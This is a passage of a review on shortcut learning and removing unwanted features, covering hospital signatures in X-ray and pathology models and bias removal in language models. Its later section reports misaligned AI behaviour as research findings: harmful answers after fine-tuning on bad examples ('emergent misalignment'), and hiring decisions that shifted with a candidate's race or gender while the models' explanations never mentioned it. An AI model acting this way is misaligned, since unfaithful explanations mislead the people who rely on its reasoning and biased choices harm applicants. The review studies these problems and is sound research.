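(Two sentences in the paper swap these scores, but spectral decoupling did better according to its figure caption and conclusions.) Adding PadChest made the training set more than ten times larger but lowered the AUROC by 0.067 with weight decay and 0.065 with spectral decoupling. The drop with spectral decoupling should have been much smaller if the penalty had stopped the network from using the source of the image. Pohjonen and colleagues attribute the higher scores to greater tolerance of changed images, but still recommend removing obvious shortcuts from the training data.

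The outside X-rays apparently came from an earlier version of COVIDx. Zhang and colleagues later found that the classes in this collection differed in contrast and sharpness, so shortcuts in the test data could have raised or lowered all four scores.

In a test with a planted shortcut, spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, close to the 87.5% reached by a network trained without the shortcut. But the team needed a more complex form of the penalty and tuned it extensively on the test data. Small changes to the settings removed much of the benefit, and the heatmaps barely differed between the two methods.

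### Estimating outside performance without outside data

Developers often have no data from another hospital, and US regulators do not generally require them to get any. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to use only the training hospital's data to estimate how well a model will perform at other hospitals.

The developers first train a model as usual and measure its home AUROC. They then shuffle the pixels within every image, train a second model of the same kind on the shuffled images, and test it on other shuffled images. Shuffling destroys the shapes that doctors use but keeps the number of dark and bright pixels, so any success of the second model probably comes from scanners, settings or other differences in how the hospital collected the data. The estimate subtracts that success:

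$$P_{\text{est}} = P_{\text{home}} - P_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5$$

Adding 0.5 accounts for the score a model gets by guessing. For example, a model trained on the Boston X-rays scored 0.85 in Boston, and its shuffled counterpart scored 0.63. The formula gives 0.72 with these rounded scores and 0.73 with the unrounded ones. The model actually scored 0.73 at Stanford.

The team tested the method on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, including scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and written discharge summaries. These are nine of the eleven comparisons:

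| Training data | Tested on | Home | Shuffled | Estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston X-rays | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Boston X-rays | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Stanford X-rays | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Boston and NIH X-rays | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT, diagnostic scans | Lung CT, planning scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
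| Heart recordings, Germany | Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, Boston | Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Ong Ly and colleagues report that the home score was too high by 0.20 on average and the estimate too low by 0.04, but errors in opposite directions cancel in those averages. Over the eleven comparisons, the average absolute error was about 0.05 for the estimate and about 0.17 for the home score. The estimate was closer in eight of them. It was less accurate than the home score in both tests of the model trained only on Stanford X-rays, whose score dropped little elsewhere, and it was off by 0.18 for the heart recordings.

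The method assumes that whatever survives the shuffling will not help at another hospital. This held fairly well, since models trained on shuffled data averaged only 0.52 on shuffled data from elsewhere. Obesity may be an exception because it makes an enlarged heart more likely and also changes the brightness of an X-ray, so brightness may still help at a new hospital. The method also misses shortcuts that depend on shape or position alone. If every X-ray had a marker of the same size and brightness, on the left for sick patients and on the right for healthy ones, shuffling would erase the difference and the estimate would be too high.

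Adding hospitals to the training data did not reliably help. The model trained on Boston and NIH X-rays together scored 0.69 at Stanford, while the model trained on Boston X-rays alone scored 0.73. This fits Zech and colleagues' finding that a network can learn to recognise each hospital in a combined dataset.

The formula is a poor way to choose between a repaired model and the original. The shuffled score is a property of the dataset and the type of network, so developers who used the same value for both models would choose the one with the higher home score. In the tuberculosis study, they would have chosen the ordinary network over ISNet.

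### Recent tests at unseen hospitals

Few recent studies name an artifact, repair the model and then test it at a hospital that supplied no data for building it. Pahde et al. and Ahsan et al. each tested their repairs on the same collections they had used to develop them, and *SilverLining* reports only an overall score across institutions.

Carloni, Tsaftaris and Colantonio (2024), in *CROCODILE*, had a stronger external test but did not name a specific artifact. They trained on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and PadChest and tested on 365,737 X-rays from Boston. One branch of their network predicts the disease and another predicts the source of the image. The training encourages the disease branch to ignore whatever helps identify the source, and builds in medical knowledge about which findings cause others.

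The new network's average AUROC in Boston was 0.761, compared with 0.647 for an ordinary network. Most of that advantage has little to do with the change of hospital, because the new network was also ahead by 0.109 on data from the training hospitals. A similar network, which separates useful from misleading features but has no source branch or medical knowledge, scored 0.754 in Boston and did slightly better than the new network on data from the training hospitals. The source branch and medical knowledge, which were meant to help with new hospitals, thus added about 0.007 in Boston. Carloni and colleagues did not target a particular cue, so their scores cannot show which shortcuts the network stopped using or whether it came to rely more on others.

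## Hospital signatures in pathology and radiology foundation models

Many developers of medical classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge collection of images, mostly without labels. The model turns each image into an embedding, or representation, and the developers train only a small classifier on the embeddings. If the embeddings contain information about which hospital an image came from, every classifier trained on them can use it as a shortcut.

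Most of the evidence comes from pathology, where laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, then stain and scan them. A scanned slide can contain more than a billion pixels, so software splits it into small patches and the foundation model computes an embedding for each.

Hospitals preserve and stain tissue differently, cut it to different thicknesses and use different scanners. A model's embeddings keep traces of these differences because training rewards the model for capturing whatever distinguishes one image from another. Patients also differ between hospitals, so a hospital that treats more advanced cancers will have different average embeddings even if its laboratory works exactly like the others. A hospital's signature includes both the technical and the medical differences, so removing the whole signature can also remove information about disease.

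### How strong the signature is

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, trained simple classifiers to identify the hospital from the embeddings of nine pathology models. On lung cancer slides from five sources, a linear classifier was right for over 90% of patches with most models. On CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals, it was right almost every time. Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of each patch to a common standard, lowered accuracy, but for most models it stayed above 80% on the lung slides and 97% on CAMELYON16.

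The team then trained classifiers to recognise tumour patches in CAMELYON16. The training sets ranged from one in which each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches to one in which all the tumour patches came from one hospital and all the normal ones from the other. The test patches always reversed the arrangement in the last training set. Accuracy fell from above 90% with the first training set to below 50% with the last, and below 20% for some models. Stain normalisation helped, but accuracy with the last set was still worse than guessing. Newer models such as UNI and Virchow encoded the hospital more strongly than older ones, but classifiers built on them lost somewhat less accuracy at intermediate imbalances, so stronger encoding of the hospital did not mean that classifiers relied on it more.

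*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found the same kind of decline in classifiers for whole slides. The size of the decline also depended on how the classifier combined the patches. ABMIL, which learns how much weight to give each patch, generally declined less.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten models on 2,000 patches that covered five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they looked up the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index over the whole collection:

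$$R_{50} = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

The index is 0.75 if an average patch has 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, UNI2-h 0.93 and Virchow2 1.2, the only score above 1. A linear classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

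They also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. With Phikon-v2, the classifier was matching patches by centre instead of by disease when it made these mistakes. The closest neighbour with the wrong label came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

### What newer models show

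The two groups later combined their work in PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. All 20 models they tested had robustness deficits. PathoROB's index, on which 1 is full robustness, uses a different scale from the earlier 2025 index. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Combining stain normalisation with embedding correction did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

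Further training can raise the index considerably. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. Every model improved, and the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 gained the most, rising from 0.47 to 0.81. Before the retraining, its embeddings of slides from five Dutch hospitals clustered partly by hospital and not by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters matched cancer status fairly well and the hospitals hardly at all, even though the retraining used no data from these hospitals. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains for every model, with scores converging near 0.9.

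Filiot and colleagues found no trade-off between robustness and performance. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. But the models that gained most in robustness were not always the ones that gained most on the tasks. Phikon-v2's robustness index rose by 0.34 and its task score by 1.7 points, compared with 0.17 and 3.4 points for Midnight-12k. These benchmarks measure overall performance and don't separately show how well a classifier works at a hospital absent from its training data.

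Radiology models have signatures too. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on chest X-ray embeddings identified the scanner's manufacturer (out of 15) with 85.7% accuracy and the institution (out of 37) with 46.6% accuracy.

### Centring and whitening at five Korean hospitals

Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, tested whether removing the signature helps at unseen hospitals. They collected 5,036 stomach tissue slides, 1,674 of them malignant, from five Korean hospitals and trained classifiers to tell malignant slides from normal ones. They tested on each hospital in turn after training on the other four. The classifiers used embeddings from GenBio-PathFM, one of the more robust models, which had a PathoROB index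 of 0.886 in Filiot and colleagues' tests before any retraining.

The simplest correction they tried is centring. For each hospital $s$, they calculated the average embedding $\mu_s$ and subtracted it from every patch:

$$\tilde x = x - \mu_s$$

Suppose one number in the embedding averages 7 at a hospital with a dark stain and 4 at a hospital with a light one. Subtracting each hospital's average gives 2 for both a patch that scores 9 at the first hospital and a patch that scores 6 at the second.

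Centring equalises the averages across hospitals but leaves other differences, such as how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. Whitening, the rescaling used in LEACE, also removes these differences when developers apply it to each hospital separately. Covariance alignment (CORAL) instead matches the pattern of variation across hospitals.

The team used a classifier that identifies a slide's hospital from its 15 nearest neighbours to measure how much of the signature remained. Always guessing the hospital with the most slides would be right 52% of the time.

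| Correction | Accuracy at identifying the hospital | AUROC for malignancy at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.820 |
| Centring | 0.709 | 0.827 |
| Whitening | about 0.58 | 0.825 |
| Covariance alignment | about 0.58 | 0.814 |

Centring removed about half of the hospital classifier's advantage over the 52% baseline, and the AUROC for malignancy rose by 0.007. That gain was not statistically significant (P = 0.10) and was about as large as the differences between repeated runs of the same set-up. Whitening and covariance alignment removed most of the remaining advantage, but neither gave better diagnostic performance than centring, so removing more information about the site does not necessarily improve generalisation.

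Vanchhay and colleagues conclude that the differences left after centring identify the hospital but are irrelevant to the task. Removing them does not help a classifier that never used them. Alternatively, whitening may have removed both useful and harmful information, with the two effects cancelling out.

Knowing the hospital also helped only a little to predict the diagnosis in these data, because between 29% and 49% of slides were malignant at each hospital. The signature did far more damage in the CAMELYON16 experiment, where the hospital could determine the diagnosis completely. The Korean result shows that removing a signature can be nearly useless when the hospital barely predicts the diagnosis, but not that removal would be useless when the hospital is a strong predictor in the training set.

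Many of the remaining errors seem to have a cause that correcting for the scanner cannot fix. At the largest hospital, four earlier versions of the team's classifier all misclassified the same 555 slides, 21% of the total. A closer look at the cells suggested that false alarms there and at one other hospital came from normal tissue whose structure resembles a tumour.

The effect of centring also varied with the method for combining patches. For a simple method that keeps only the highest value of each feature across patches, centring raised the AUROC from 0.843 to 0.851, and the gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For ACMIL, a more complex method, the AUROC went from 0.839 to 0.837.

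### Whether centring needs images from the new hospital

In its standard form, centring needs slides from each new hospital to calculate that hospital's average $\mu_s$, so developers cannot finish the repair in advance. The team calculated the test hospital's average from its own slides, without using their diagnoses. Ten unlabelled slides were enough to bring the mean AUROC within 0.001 of the result with all the hospital's slides, and the model did not need retraining.

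The team also tested a version that uses no data from the new hospital, so developers could ship it in advance. It subtracts the average of the four training hospitals' means instead. For the full model, which combines two patch sizes, this version lowered the AUROC only from 0.837 to 0.836.

This small loss does not prove that the correction at the new hospital is unnecessary, because AUROC is a poor test of it. If a classifier's score is a linear function of the embedding, subtracting the same average from every slide at a hospital changes all the scores there by the same amount, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC within that hospital stay the same. The study's networks are not linear, but they may behave similarly. However, decisions depend on a fixed threshold, so a shift in scores can affect them greatly. With ACMIL, centring lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 73.4% although the AUROC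 hardly changed.

One possible reason is that centring removes part of the difference in disease rates. Suppose malignancy shifts the average embedding of a slide by $m$. The hospital average then includes $0.49m$ at the hospital where 49% of slides are malignant, and $0.29m$ at a hospital where 29% are. After centring, two identical malignant slides from these hospitals differ by $0.20m$, and the slide from the hospital with more cancer looks less malignant. The same mixing of disease and shortcut affects linear concept erasure.

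### What stays readable once the diagnosis is known

The hospital classifier in the Korean study worked on malignant and normal slides together. He et al. show why such a test can miss information that remains within each diagnosis. They are concerned about privacy, because hospitals increasingly share embeddings instead of images, and a recipient who needs the embeddings for one diagnosis should not learn other things about the patients.

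They did not erase the hospital. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a single hospital in New Zealand, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube as the information to erase. The two are closely linked:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube | Share with a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 | 39% |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 | 1% |

The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. Conditional leakage is the additional information the embedding carries about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

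An invented example shows how such leakage can survive LEACE, which equalises the average embeddings of X-rays with and without a tube. Suppose there are 100 X-rays of each kind, and one number in the erased embedding has these averages:

| | With a tube | Without a tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 5 (80 X-rays) | 8 (20 X-rays) |
| No collapsed lung | 0 (20 X-rays) | 3 (80 X-rays) |
| All | 4 | 4 |

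The overall averages are equal, but within each diagnosis, the score is 3 points lower for X-rays with a tube. If a patient is known to have a collapsed lung, a score near 5 suggests a tube and a score near 8 suggests no tube.

The actual results followed this pattern. He and colleagues used RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, and compared LEACE with their alternative, erasure within each diagnosis. All the figures are AUROCs:

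| Embeddings | Tube, all X-rays | Tube, within a diagnosis | Collapsed lung, linear classifier | Collapsed lung, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| LEACE | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.897 |
| Erasure within each diagnosis | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.865 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embeddings still predicted the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. A hospital that tested all X-rays together could wrongly conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis, because they predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis does (0.804 against 0.886). The alternative left the tube about as predictable among patients with the same diagnosis but did far less harm to the linear classifier. A test on all X-rays together would have wrongly shown it leaking more than LEACE.

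LEACE worsened the detection of collapsed lungs mainly in patients who already had a tube. Before erasure, the linear classifier distinguished collapsed lungs from X-rays showing neither a collapsed lung nor a tube with an AUROC of 0.949 when the patient had a tube and 0.886 when the patient did not. After LEACE, these figures fell to 0.614 and 0.808, so the classifier now performed worse on patients with a tube than on those without one.

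An older correction, which uses regression to subtract the average effect of an attribute, did worse. Among cases with the same diagnosis, it made the tube easier to predict from the embeddings than it was before correction, raising the AUROC of a small neural network by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the foundation model.

He and colleagues recommend testing for leakage within each diagnosis, with both linear and nonlinear predictors. Before erasing an attribute, hospitals should use the paper's formula to estimate how much this would worsen the diagnosis. If the attribute and the diagnosis are strongly associated, hospitals should erase within each diagnosis and make sure every combination of the two has enough cases. Since no linear method stops a nonlinear predictor, they may also need to restrict who can use the data.

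The medical evidence covers one pair of attributes at one hospital, and only 170 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung. It does not show whether either kind of erasure works at other hospitals. The same problem could still affect hospital signatures, because disease rates differ between hospitals. A classifier that identifies the hospital no better than chance across all patients might do better than chance among those with cancer.

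### Passing the image through words

A more radical approach is to discard the image embedding and keep only a description. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, built a system called GLMP that works in four steps:

1. A pathology foundation model, Virchow2, sorts the patches of a slide into clusters of similar tissue.
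2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, describes each cluster. Its instructions ask for cell shapes and tissue structure and exclude colour and brightness.
3. A text encoder turns each description into an embedding.
4. Each patch receives a weighted average of these embeddings, based on how closely it resembles each cluster.

The team then measured how often a linear classifier could identify the hospital:

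| Slides | Guessing | GLMP | Seven pathology models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, two Dutch hospitals | 50% | 62% | above 99% |
| Lung cancer, three sources | 33% | 48% | 72% to 99.7% |
| Skin tumours, two Spanish hospitals | 50% | 53% | 95% to 99.8% |
| Skin cancer, two German hospitals | 50% | 62% | 86% to 93% |

Some of this difference may come from the study's design. All the patches of a slide share the same few descriptions, and each collection contains only 30 to 60 slides, so the classifier had few distinct examples from which to learn a hospital's style. But the instructions also mattered, because the hospital became much easier to identify when the team asked the language model to describe the staining as well.

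GLMP also did better on the diagnosis at unseen hospitals. On the lung slides, some pathology models recognised tumour patches more accurately when the training data included the test hospital, but GLMP beat all of them when it did not. Neither stain normalisation nor adversarial removal of hospital information reduced the other models' performance losses much. In a version of the CAMELYON16 test with the hospitals fully reversed, GLMP lost no accuracy, while the other models' AUROC fell to nearly zero without stain normalisation. GLMP lost performance in the reversed test on the lung slides, but it was the only model to stay above 0.5.

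The text leaves out a scanner's noise, but it also leaves out any sign of disease that the language model overlooks, so the choice of model matters. With the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy at recognising tumours on the lymph node slides fell from 91% to 74%. Two models with downloadable weights also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the lung slides.

### Training on the shapes of cell nuclei

Developers can also leave the signature in place and encourage the model to use a core feature. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024) took this approach with cell nuclei in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*. Cancer changes the shape and arrangement of nuclei, which vary much less between laboratories than colour and texture do.

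During training, another network outlines the nuclei in each image $x$ to make a black-and-white mask $x'$. The classifier has to recognise cancer from both, and a penalty keeps their internal representations $z$ and $z'$ close together:

$$L = \lambda\,\lVert z - z'\rVert_2^2 + L_{\text{class}}(x) + L_{\text{class}}(x')$$

In half the cases, training also blacks out everything in the image except the nuclei, which makes the two versions easier to match. After training, the classifier needs only the ordinary image.

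The penalty resembles the one in ActDiff, which compared whole X-rays with versions whose background had been shuffled. But a mask of nuclei contains no colour or texture, so it also removes the scanner's effects inside the region of interest.

The team trained a ResNet-50, not a pathology foundation model, on slides from one of five Dutch hospitals and tested it on the other four. They repeated this for every hospital, training ten networks each time. They also tested the networks on two outside collections, only once, at the end. All three methods in the table also randomly varied the colours of the training images. L2D, a competing method, trains on artificially restyled images.

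| Test slides | Ordinary training | L2D | Shape-focused training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, four unseen hospitals | 85.5% | 89.1% | 91.8% |
| Breast tumours, outside collection | 71.7% | 75.1% | 78.8% |
| Tumours of six other organs | 65.6% | 69.1% | 70.6% |

Without the colour variation, ordinary training reached 62.4% accuracy at the unseen hospitals, and shape-focused training reached 89.2%. The benefit of shape-focused training depended on the training hospital. It raised accuracy from 74.8% to 90.4% for networks trained at the hospital where ordinary training did worst, but lowered it from 93.1% to 91.8% at the hospital where ordinary training did best.

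Tomar and colleagues also edited the test images to check what the networks relied on. Accuracy hardly changed when they filled the nuclei with a uniform dark colour, which removes texture but keeps shape. It fell to chance when they painted over the nuclei with surrounding tissue. These results are direct evidence that the networks used the intended feature.

The method depends on knowing a core feature that is stable across hospitals and that software can outline. It did worse than L2D on tumours of the kidney and the womb lining. The team tested only one task. In a preliminary trial with a small vision transformer, the method kept its advantage at the unseen Dutch hospitals, but results on the outside collections were mixed.

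## Removing unwanted features from language models

Researchers have used the same kinds of repair to remove information about gender and race, as well as harmful tendencies, from language models. Language models have no direct equivalent of a hospital, so researchers must decide what counts as a new site before they can test whether a repair still works there.

### New prompts in place of new hospitals

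For a language model, the closest equivalent of an unseen site is a kind of prompt missing from the data used for the repair. The new prompts may have a different format, such as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, or be longer and include details from a real workplace. Developers may also train the model further, which changes the model itself and can undo the repair.

Even tiny changes to a prompt can affect how harmful a model's answer is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) language models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. They then added one or a few random word fragments to the end of each test question. These additions hardly changed the meaning, but the harmfulness of the answers varied between versions of the same question by an average of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point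 scale, depending on the model.

The comparison with hospitals is inexact in several ways. A chest X-ray usually has one correct label for pneumonia, while a request for advice has many acceptable answers, so researchers often ask another language model to grade the output. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the results depend on the choice of grader and scoring thresholds, and that harmful behaviour can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability. Li, Dai and colleagues compared their grader with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of only 0.60.

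A good average on a test set is also less reassuring for a language model than it would be at a hospital, where researchers can sample from a definite group of patients. Nobody can draw a representative sample of all future prompts, and some users deliberately search for prompts that make a model fail.

Language models are easier to test than X-ray models in one respect. Although researchers cannot vary a patient's race while keeping everything else in an X-ray the same, they can change only the name on a résumé and directly measure whether a language model relies on it.

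### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

Alavi proved that if two features always agree, training data cannot show which is the core feature. For this situation, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a method in which a person supplies the missing information by reading the model's internal features.

Their example uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier averaged the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, over each biography and applied a linear layer to the result.

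SHIFT has four steps:

1. Sparse autoencoders split the model's activity into features. For each feature $a$, the team estimated how much the classifier's loss $m$ on a biography $x$ would change if the feature were zero:

$$\text{effect}(a) = m(x \mid a=0) - m(x)$$

Testing thousands of features one by one would be slow, so the researchers approximated each feature's effect from gradients and kept the 67 features with large effects.

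2. A person inspected each of these features, looking at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most without it. The team judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-associated words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN".
3. They set the 55 irrelevant features to zero.
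4. Optionally, they refitted the linear layer on the original training set, where gender and profession still coincided.

The next table shows the results on the balanced test set. The second column shows how often the output matched the person's gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
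| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Limited to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed automatically | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed automatically | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are equally large, the first two columns also determine the classifier's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar combinations. The original classifier was right for 99.3% of male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. Deleting the features lowered the first figure to 92.5% and raised the second to 84.5%, and refitting raised them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

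Refitting was a demanding test because it rewards a classifier for using any remaining gender information, as happened with LEACE. With SHIFT, the output matched gender slightly less often after refitting, which suggests that the deletions had left little gender information that a linear layer could easily use. But refitting changed only that layer, so the language model could not develop new gender features.

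The two automatic methods used the balanced data to find the features or neurons with the greatest effect on gender predictions. The human choices, made without any balanced data, matched the automatic choice of features on overall accuracy and did better on the worst-performing group. People could not do the same with individual neurons. Raters scored the neurons most important to this task at an average of 36 out of 100 for interpretability, and the sparse features at 81.5.

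The test biographies came from the same collection as the training biographies and differed only in how they combined gender and profession. Apart from the refitting, Marks and colleagues did not look for a replacement cue. Testing on a balanced set like this would miss any other cue that separates professors from nurses in this collection but not elsewhere.

### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

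SHIFT depends on an autoencoder that puts gender and profession into separate features. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT's task, called spurious correlation removal.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes how the score works. Researchers train a linear probe on biased data, where the intended and the unwanted label go together. They train a second probe on the unwanted label and use it to choose the features to set to zero. They then measure the first probe's accuracy on balanced data, without retraining it. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the score is

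$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

A score of 1 means the removal recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and 0 means it recovered none. Applied to the table above, the formula gives 0.86 for the features people chose and 0.44 for the automatically chosen neurons.

The benchmark replaces the human judge with labels for the shortcut. It therefore tests whether an autoencoder separates two known concepts, while SHIFT also tests whether a person can recognise a shortcut that nobody has labelled. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), this part of the benchmark uses only two datasets. A companion test, targeted probe perturbation, measures side effects. It removes the features most important for recognising one class, such as one profession, and compares the loss of accuracy for that class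 with the average loss for the others.

Neither test changes the kind of text, and there is some evidence that doing so would lower the scores. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did poorly on data unlike the autoencoder's training data. The paper suggests that autoencoders learn shortcuts of their own and that masking during training reduces the problem. If so, a feature that looks like "gender" in one kind of text may respond to something else in another, and deleting it there would remove the wrong thing. The same risk applies to the features that Ahsan and colleagues muted in image classifiers.

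### Hiring decisions in realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) comes closest to a test at an unseen hospital. The researchers asked language models whether to interview applicants for computing jobs. They used real résumés but changed the names and pronouns to make each applicant appear to be a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

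These instructions seemed to work with short prompts, where the interview rates for Black and White candidates were nearly equal. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B selected Black candidates for interviews 11.6 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumés. The leading commercial models of the time also developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

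Whenever a clear bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but removing it left gaps of similar size. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap in prompts with Meta's details, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even in the 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on a résumé changed with the candidate's identity.

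To repair four models with downloadable weights, the researchers needed directions for race and gender. They took these from short decision scenarios that a language model had written for an earlier study, and used none of the résumés. At each layer, they subtracted the average activity for one group from the average for the other, adjusted for how much each coordinate varies, and scaled the result to length one. Call this direction $u$, and let $b$ be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. While the model runs, the repair changes its activity $v$ to

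$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

for race and for gender, at every layer and every word. If the two groups average 1 and 3 along the direction, the repair sets every applicant to 2. Setting the value to zero instead worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The next table is calculated from their raw results. It gives the average size of the racial gap over the four instructions, in percentage points, regardless of which group it favours:

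| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 1.9 |

The repair returned the gaps to about the size they had been in the short prompts, although the directions came from a very different kind of text. It also reduced the gaps when the researchers used General Motors' details and told the models to be highly selective.

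Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5 points. That is true of averages over the four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions partly cancel, but the bias was larger with some individual instructions. With one, the repaired Gemma-3 12B selected women for interviews 5.4 points more often than men, a larger gap than the 3.6 points before the repair. Each rate is based on 222 decisions, so chance could explain a change of that size.

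They also tested a different cue for race by replacing the names with membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). Gemma-3 12B favoured the Black colleges by 7.6 points on average before the repair and the mostly White universities by 2.1 points after it. This is good evidence that the directions, which came from explicit signs of race, also captured race when the model had to infer it. But the researchers did not check whether the repaired models relied more on other characteristics, such as age or disability.

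### Equal treatment with different decisions

The repair had the side effect of lowering scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The repair also changed how many candidates the models would interview. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the repair and 67% of both after it. Correcting bias alone would not push the rate above what either group had before, so the repair seems to have made this model more lenient in general, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. Mistral's rates fell from 34% for White and 46% for Black candidates to 33% for both, so the gap closed almost entirely because the model accepted fewer Black candidates.

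As with centring in pathology models, the ranking may hardly change even though the decisions do. The study measures equal treatment, but it cannot show which rate gives better decisions, because the résumés have no label for who deserved an interview.

### A race subspace that depended on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had earlier found much weaker generalisation in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested small models on invented university and job applicants whose names suggested their race.

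They searched for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry race. Let $P$ keep the part of the activity inside the subspace and $P^{\perp}$ the rest. For a target applicant $t$ and a source applicant $s$, they replaced the target's activity $H(t)$ with

$$H'(t) = P^{\perp}H(t) + P\,H(s)$$

Training adjusted the subspace until swapping the model's activity inside it between applicants changed the decision in the same way as swapping their names. In Gemma 2B, the best subspace for university admissions reproduced the effect of a new name in 85% of cases. To remove bias, the researchers replaced the model's activity inside the subspace for each applicant with the average over all races.

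The bias score measures how much a model's decisions vary when the same qualifications are presented under each of four races. It is 0 if all four decisions are the same and 50 if the model accepts two and rejects two. On the admissions task used to find the subspace, averaging lowered the score from 13.5 to 5.8.

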